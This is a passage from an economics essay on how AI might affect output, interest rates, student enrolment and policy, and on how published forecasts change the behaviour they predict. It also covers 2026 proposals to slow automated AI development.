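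Investment accounts for most of the difference. In Imas's simple version, the money owners save disappears. In the extreme scenario, by contrast, the capital stock is 56 per cent larger than without AI, and the firms that build data centres and power stations pay wages and buy materials. Savings go unused only if firms will not invest them even at the lowest interest rate the central bank can set. Imas adds this possibility in a second version, where investment starts at 15 per cent of output. After labour's share collapses, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep output at 100. If firms will not invest that much, output falls to about 37.

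Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse quickly and people have always found new things to want, from air conditioning to video games. Governments would also probably act before output fell that far. This last reason seems the strongest, because a government can send people money within weeks, while nobody knows what rich households will want to buy in 2040. Imas still expects weak spending to keep growth near the lower end of current forecasts.

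The dangers of too little saving and too little spending depend on different assumptions about who owns capital. *Robots Are Us* assumes that the owners are retired people who spend what they have, while Imas's model assumes that they are rich people who save four fifths of any extra income. Historical estimates suggest that wealthy households spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, which makes a shortage of spending more plausible than a shortage of saving. Imas suggests a public fund that pays everyone a dividend from shares they can't sell. This would help in both cases because people would have both money to spend and invested assets.

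### Should interest rates already be higher?

If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates should therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. Economists often assume that when someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth a quarter as much to them. A person who expects to consume 15 per cent more next year then values next year's dollar at 1/1.15², or 76 cents. If impatience adds another 1 per cent to the return they require, they will save only at a return of about 34 per cent after inflation. At ordinary growth of 1.5 per cent, a return of about 4 per cent is enough. If investors were certain that three of the next ten years would bring growth of 15 per cent, the return on a safe ten-year bond would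 be about 12 per cent a year.

Fear that AI will kill everyone also raises interest rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. If people believe the chance is 1 per cent a year, rates rise by about one percentage point. High rates could therefore reflect either optimism or fear about AI.

The argument also applies to Korinek and colleagues' forecasts. In their extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 per cent in a year and capital returns 8.3 per cent, far less than 34. They acknowledge that growth does not affect the return in their model, and that adding this link could raise the return substantially. With a higher return, capital would be scarcer and wages and output would be lower than in their table.

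The main objection is that the people who lend may not be the people who expect to get rich. An office worker who fears losing a job to AI may save more, which lowers interest rates. The Minneapolis Fed describes how optimism raises rates and worry about jobs lowers them. Uncertainty about future incomes encourages saving too. The historical link between growth and real interest rates is also disputed. Chow and colleagues find a positive link for medium-term rates, but several earlier studies, most using shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative one.

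Bond yields around AI news do not fit the simple argument. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. Under the simple argument, this would mean that investors responded to faster progress by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi offer other explanations, for example that AI shifts income to rich households who save more, or that it makes government debt safer by improving the public finances, but they can't tell which is right.

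### Real rates in late 2026

Interest rates have nonetheless risen. Ten-year US government bonds paid 2.91 per cent above inflation on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.84 per cent at an auction that Tipswatch reported in November 2025. An August auction of thirty-year bonds produced a real yield of 2.97 per cent, the highest in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). If expected growth alone explained the rise in the ten-year yield, investors would now expect consumption to grow about half a point a year faster than they did a year ago. Consumption would then be about 5 per cent higher after ten years than they previously expected, which is well short of explosive growth.

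Expected growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Morningstar (2026) notes that the inflation investors expect over thirty years has stayed near 2.3 per cent, so the increase is in real rates. But oil prices, government borrowing and the central bank's plans can all raise real rates. AI investment can also raise them because firms are competing for savings, though the Minneapolis Fed says weak house-building is offsetting much of the effect of that investment for now.

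Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the *neutral rate*, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three days around each major AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise. However, their data end in 2025, and the total for AI releases leaves out what investors learn about AI on other days.

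Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, and has slightly raised his estimate of the neutral rate. Chair Kevin Warsh thinks AI will lower costs enough to allow lower rates.

Higher rates do make a collapse in spending less likely in the near future. Two-year US government bonds yielded 4.86 per cent before inflation in early December, so the central bank could cut rates a long way before reaching the floor that Imas's second version requires.

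## Reactions to the forecasts themselves

If enough people act on a forecast of AI's economic effects, they can make it wrong. Bond investors trade, students choose subjects and governments draft laws based on what they expect AI to do years later, and many of them take those expectations from published forecasts.

### Self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear that it is failing. They rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that the predicted event doesn't happen. This is now usually called a *self-defeating forecast*. Merton pointed out that astronomers don't have this problem, since their predictions don't affect the orbit of Halley's comet.

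An accountant who retrains as a nurse after losing her job to AI is responding to AI, while a school-leaver who chooses nursing after reading that AI will replace accountants is responding to a forecast. The school-leaver might have made the same choice even if the forecast had no basis. People are responding to a forecast if they would have acted differently had it not been published. These responses can start earlier than responses to AI itself, many years before any jobs are lost, and they will continue for as long as people believe the forecast.

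### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Two papers published in 1954 argued otherwise. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which a poll may attract voters to the leader or to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of their shared argument. Let *F* be the published forecast and *R*(*F*) the outcome after people have read it. The forecast comes true if

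*F* = *R*(*F*)

Suppose that 100 workers would enter a field if nobody published a forecast, and that every two predicted entrants deter one person, because people expect the field to be crowded. Then a forecast of *F* entrants leads to *R*(*F*) = 100 − 0.5*F* actual entrants. If a forecaster publishes 100, only 50 people will enter. If the forecaster then publishes 50 for the next, identical group, 75 will enter. The only forecast that comes true is 100/1.5, or about 67, because it deters about 33 people. This is the formula for damping feedback with *k* = 0.5, except that people are reacting to the forecast instead of the outcome.

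Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The outcome can't fall below the lowest possible forecast or rise above the highest, so as the forecast moves from one limit to the other, the two must be equal at some point.

Governments can make an outcome jump when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose unemployment will reach 12 per cent without a new law and 6 per cent with it, and parliament will pass the law only if the official forecast is 10 per cent or more. Any forecast of 10 or more then leads to 6 per cent unemployment, and any lower forecast leads to 12, so no single published figure can come true.

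In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters can learn to be right on average, even when people's responses change abruptly, if they choose their forecasts partly at random. In the example, an office could publish 9.9 per cent two times out of three and 10 per cent the rest of the time. Unemployment would then average 10 per cent, close to the average forecast, although every forecast would be off by at least two percentage points. Perdomo warns that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. They also require many repetitions, and a country has only one unemployment rate a year.

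Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that even when a correct forecast exists, finding it takes full knowledge of *R*, including how many people will believe the forecast. If only half of the workers in the example believe it, every four predicted entrants deter one person, and the correct forecast is 80. If the forecaster still publishes 67, then 83 people will enter. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that some otherwise well-behaved model economies have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

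Palacio-Vera also separates people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Forecasts tend to be self-defeating among the first group and self-fulfilling among the second. Someone choosing a career could belong to either group. They might avoid a field they expect to be crowded because there would be more competition for jobs, or avoid one they expect others to avoid because it may seem to have no future.

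### Students and the cobweb

In 1976 the economist Richard Freeman applied the farmers' cobweb cycle to engineers, with students in place of growers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the steps. When the US government founded its space agency in 1958, demand for engineers jumped. Training new ones took about four years, so wages rose and employers complained of a shortage. The high wages attracted students, who graduated together and pushed wages down. Then people talked of a glut, and enrolment fell.

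Suppose that 100,000 engineers earn $100,000 each, and new demand raises their pay to $118,000. Each extra $1,000 of pay eventually attracts 800 more engineers, and each extra 1,000 engineers lowers pay by $1,000. If students choose engineering based on current pay, four years later there will be 114,400 engineers earning $103,600. After another four years there will be about 102,900 engineers earning about $115,100. The swings shrink until there are 108,000 engineers earning $110,000. In practice the swings would be smaller, because each graduating class is much smaller than the number of engineers already working.

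A good forecast would prevent this cycle. If a trusted office announced at the start that engineers would earn $110,000 in four years, 8,000 more people would train, and pay would be $110,000, as forecast. The 1954 papers described this kind of correct public forecast. If the office instead forecast that pay would stay at the current $118,000, too many students would train, and the glut would follow.

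Engineering is unusually prone to cobweb cycles. Kuehn and Salzman explain that engineers need a long, prescribed course of study and firms can't easily find substitutes for their skills, so a shortage can raise wages sharply. A 1988 master's thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, repeated Freeman's analysis for 1948–72 and extended it to 1986. Its model followed actual enrolment closely, and engineers' starting salaries relative to those of other graduates were among the most important influences on enrolment.

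Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, also found enrolment very sensitive to career prospects, but their model fitted the data reasonably well with students who partly anticipate future demand. A good fit therefore doesn't show that students look only at the present. According to the National Academies summary of their work, they tried several assumptions about students' expectations, including that students consider only current wages, and concluded that students look ahead. If so, enrolment should swing less than in a simple cobweb. Temporary visas also dampen the cycle, because since 1990 American employers have been able to bring in more engineers from abroad within about a year.

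### The fall in computer science

Enrolment in American computer science programmes looks like the first half of a cobweb cycle. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that the number of students in four-year programmes rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell by 11 per cent to 206,442 in 2025. For autumn 2026, the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports a further fall of 12.4 per cent in computer and information science at four-year colleges. That would leave about 181,000 students, 22 per cent below the peak but still a fifth more than in 2018. Enrolment in the subject also fell by 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students.

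Total college enrolment barely changed (up 0.2 per cent), so students were choosing other subjects. Health, which mostly involves work that AI affects less, grew by 6.2 per cent at four-year colleges. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 final-year students are majoring in computer science but only 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch. Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14 per cent, as Bensen (2026) reports in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*

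It is less clear that predictions about AI caused the fall. MarketWatch reports that many high-school students concluded that AI would do much of the coding, but also that job cuts at technology companies made them more uneasy. Students would have noticed the job cuts without any forecast. Employment of young software developers peaked in late 2022 and enrolment peaked two years later, roughly as Freeman's model implies. But forecasts of AI replacing programmers also multiplied in those years, and enrolment totals include students who chose their subject up to four years earlier, so the timing can't show whether predictions caused the fall. A trial that showed forecasts to some applicants and withheld them from others would be much better evidence.

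Money also affects enrollment. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists the cost of college and new limits on federal loans to graduate students alongside uncertainty about AI. Loan limits may explain part of the decline among graduate students, but they can hardly explain why undergraduates moved from computing to health.

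The totals also exaggerate how far students have turned away from the subject. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes psychology and music students taking courses in AI. At Northwestern University, the number of new computer science majors is shrinking, but the department is trying to hire three more professors to teach non-majors. Some of these students may later write software with AI tools in other occupations, and a count of computer science graduates will not include them.

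Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University, a for-profit college in Utah, told MarketWatch that low enrolment and renewed demand for technical workers could eventually create a shortage of graduates. He has a financial interest in enrolment, but his reasoning is sound. If about a quarter of the students graduate each year, the fall in enrolment since 2024 will eventually mean 13,000 fewer graduates a year. The United States has roughly 1.7 million software developers, so each year's shortfall would equal less than 1 per cent of the workforce. Employers will notice the difference within a few years if demand for developers grows at its old pace, but not if AI cuts demand by a tenth.

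A shortage could also make the forecast come true. Firms that can't find junior developers may buy AI systems to do the work, and would then have less reason to hire the next class of graduates. Whether a warning about a career proves wrong because people heed it therefore depends on how easily machines can replace the people it deters. A wrong warning can also do harm. If students had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, hospitals would now be even shorter of radiologists.

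Students would find it hard to get better advice, because economists are unsure too. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports on a May 2026 poll of US economists by Chicago Booth, a business school. Nearly 70 per cent agreed that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain over the next ten years, and almost two thirds were uncertain whether it would substantially raise unemployment.

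### Population projections as a reason for policy

Governments acted on population projections long before anyone could check them. In *The Future Has No Data*, the historian Nils Gilman describes how the French demographer Jacques Bertillon warned that a low birth rate was weakening France against Germany. Bertillon founded a campaign group in 1896, and his proposals helped shape a 1920 law that restricted contraception and abortion. French fertility remained low between the wars, so the law can't have raised births by much.

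After the Second World War, governments worried instead about rapid population growth. Keyfitz recalls that international agencies could not at first promote birth control, so they promoted censuses, hoping that poor countries would limit births once they knew how fast their populations were growing. But the same numbers could lead to very different policies. Many governments welcomed the census because it confirmed their standing as nations and supported their claims to disputed territory.

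China's case shows the most direct link between a projection and a policy. Around 1980 the missile scientist Song Jian and his colleagues calculated that the country would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each, and supporters of the one-child rule used the figure. Most of the fall in births came before the rule, so the projection was less self-defeating than it might appear. Fertility had already dropped from about six children per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979, and the government's campaign during that decade for later marriage and smaller families probably contributed a good deal.

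Fertility also fell a long way in countries without such programmes. In Brazil, which never had a national birth-control programme, it fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to below three by the early 1990s.

An experiment in the Matlab area of Bangladesh gives a better idea of what a programme can do. In 1977, health workers there began taking contraceptives to homes in about half of 141 villages. By 1982, fertility in those villages was about 15 per cent lower than in the others, and the gap lasted into the 1990s. National fertility roughly halved over about the same period. If the programme had reached every village and lowered fertility as much, it would have accounted for about three tenths of the national fall. The true share could be higher, because the comparison villages had ordinary government clinics, or lower, because few national programmes were as thorough. Family planning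 programmes probably caused less than half of the worldwide decline in fertility, but enough to change projections noticeably. Only part of this effect was a reaction to the projections, since some governments would have opened clinics anyway for women's health.

Policy can also reverse. In 1976–77, during emergency rule, Indian officials carried out about 8 million sterilisations, many of them on people who had been pressured to accept. The government lost the 1977 election, and the number fell below a million the following year. A projection based on the 1976 rate would have been wrong within months.

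### Proposals to slow AI

Forecasts that AI will soon speed up its own development have led to several proposals in 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

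On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

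None of these measures was in force in early December 2026. The letter is a request, Amodei's outline is a proposal from one executive, and negotiations on the Compact are due next year. The measures are mainly about keeping control of AI, and none would directly protect jobs, but they could affect growth and employment by changing how quickly AI improves.

Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every six months. Adding a wait of two or three months to each cycle would lengthen it to eight or nine, so five generations would take 40 to 45 months instead of 30. The delay would be shorter if the company could do other useful work while waiting. Even so, a delay of a year would matter a great deal to forecasts for 2030, such as those of Korinek and colleagues.

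If governments adopted such rules because they believed forecasts of very fast progress, the rules would slow progress and make the forecasts look wrong. Critics would probably cite them as more failed predictions. The forecasters could reply that the warning had worked, but so could anyone whose forecast failed for other reasons. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need evidence that officials had relied on the forecast and that the rules had delayed a particular model.

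### Forecasting the politics

To include such policies, a forecaster must predict what legislatures will do. Amodei's plan shows how uncertain this is. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed an earlier call for a slowdown, yet David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Elections, accidents and rivalry with China could change the plan's prospects. Keyfitz's objection to using the business cycle in population forecasts applies here too, since politics may be harder to predict than AI's capabilities.

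Forecasters can instead publish a separate forecast for each policy. In the unemployment example, no single figure could come true because parliament would react to it. But the office could publish two figures, 12 per cent without the law and 6 per cent with it, and both would be right whatever parliament did. CBO's projections under current law are half of such a pair.

Readers can combine conditional forecasts with their own view of politics. Suppose a model forecasts that AI will raise output by 8.3 per cent by 2030 without a delay and by 5 per cent with one. Someone who thinks a delay has a 30 per cent chance should expect a rise of about 7.3 per cent. If two people disagree about that figure, they can check whether they disagree about the effects of AI or about what Congress will do.

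Covering every combination of three policies that a government may or may not adopt takes eight conditional forecasts, and most offices will publish only a few. In each one, forecasters must still allow for how workers, students and investors would react to it. Readers may also ignore the conditions. Keyfitz found that users of population projections often picked whichever result matched their own idea of the future, and a table of random numbers would have served those users as well.

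It also matters who does the forecasting. Keyfitz wanted standard scenarios, like the Census Bureau's middle projection, for taxes, employment and much else, so that debate would centre on policy instead of each side's private numbers. He thought an agency that forecasts the results of its own policies resembles a company auditing its own books. He was troubled by a 1975 forecast that American electricity supply would have to grow two and a half times by 1990. The forecast took little account of rising prices, even though households were already insulating their homes and switching to gas. Such a figure could help persuade regulators to approve power stations.

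Some of the most detailed AI scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute, whose parent company sells AI and whose chief executive is campaigning for legislation. The assumptions of the underlying model are public, so others can check the calculations. But a forecaster with a stake in the outcome can also be accurate by influencing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which the forecaster finds out what people will do, from steering, in which the forecast pushes people towards the predicted behaviour. If firms buy AI systems because they have read that their competitors soon will, a forecast of rapid adoption may come true even if it was not a good estimate.

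A statistical office with no product to sell would have less reason to use its forecasts to influence people's responses. Its conditional forecasts would still be hard to check, because only one policy is adopted. If parliament passes a law and unemployment is 6 per cent, nobody can observe whether it would have reached 12 per cent without the law.
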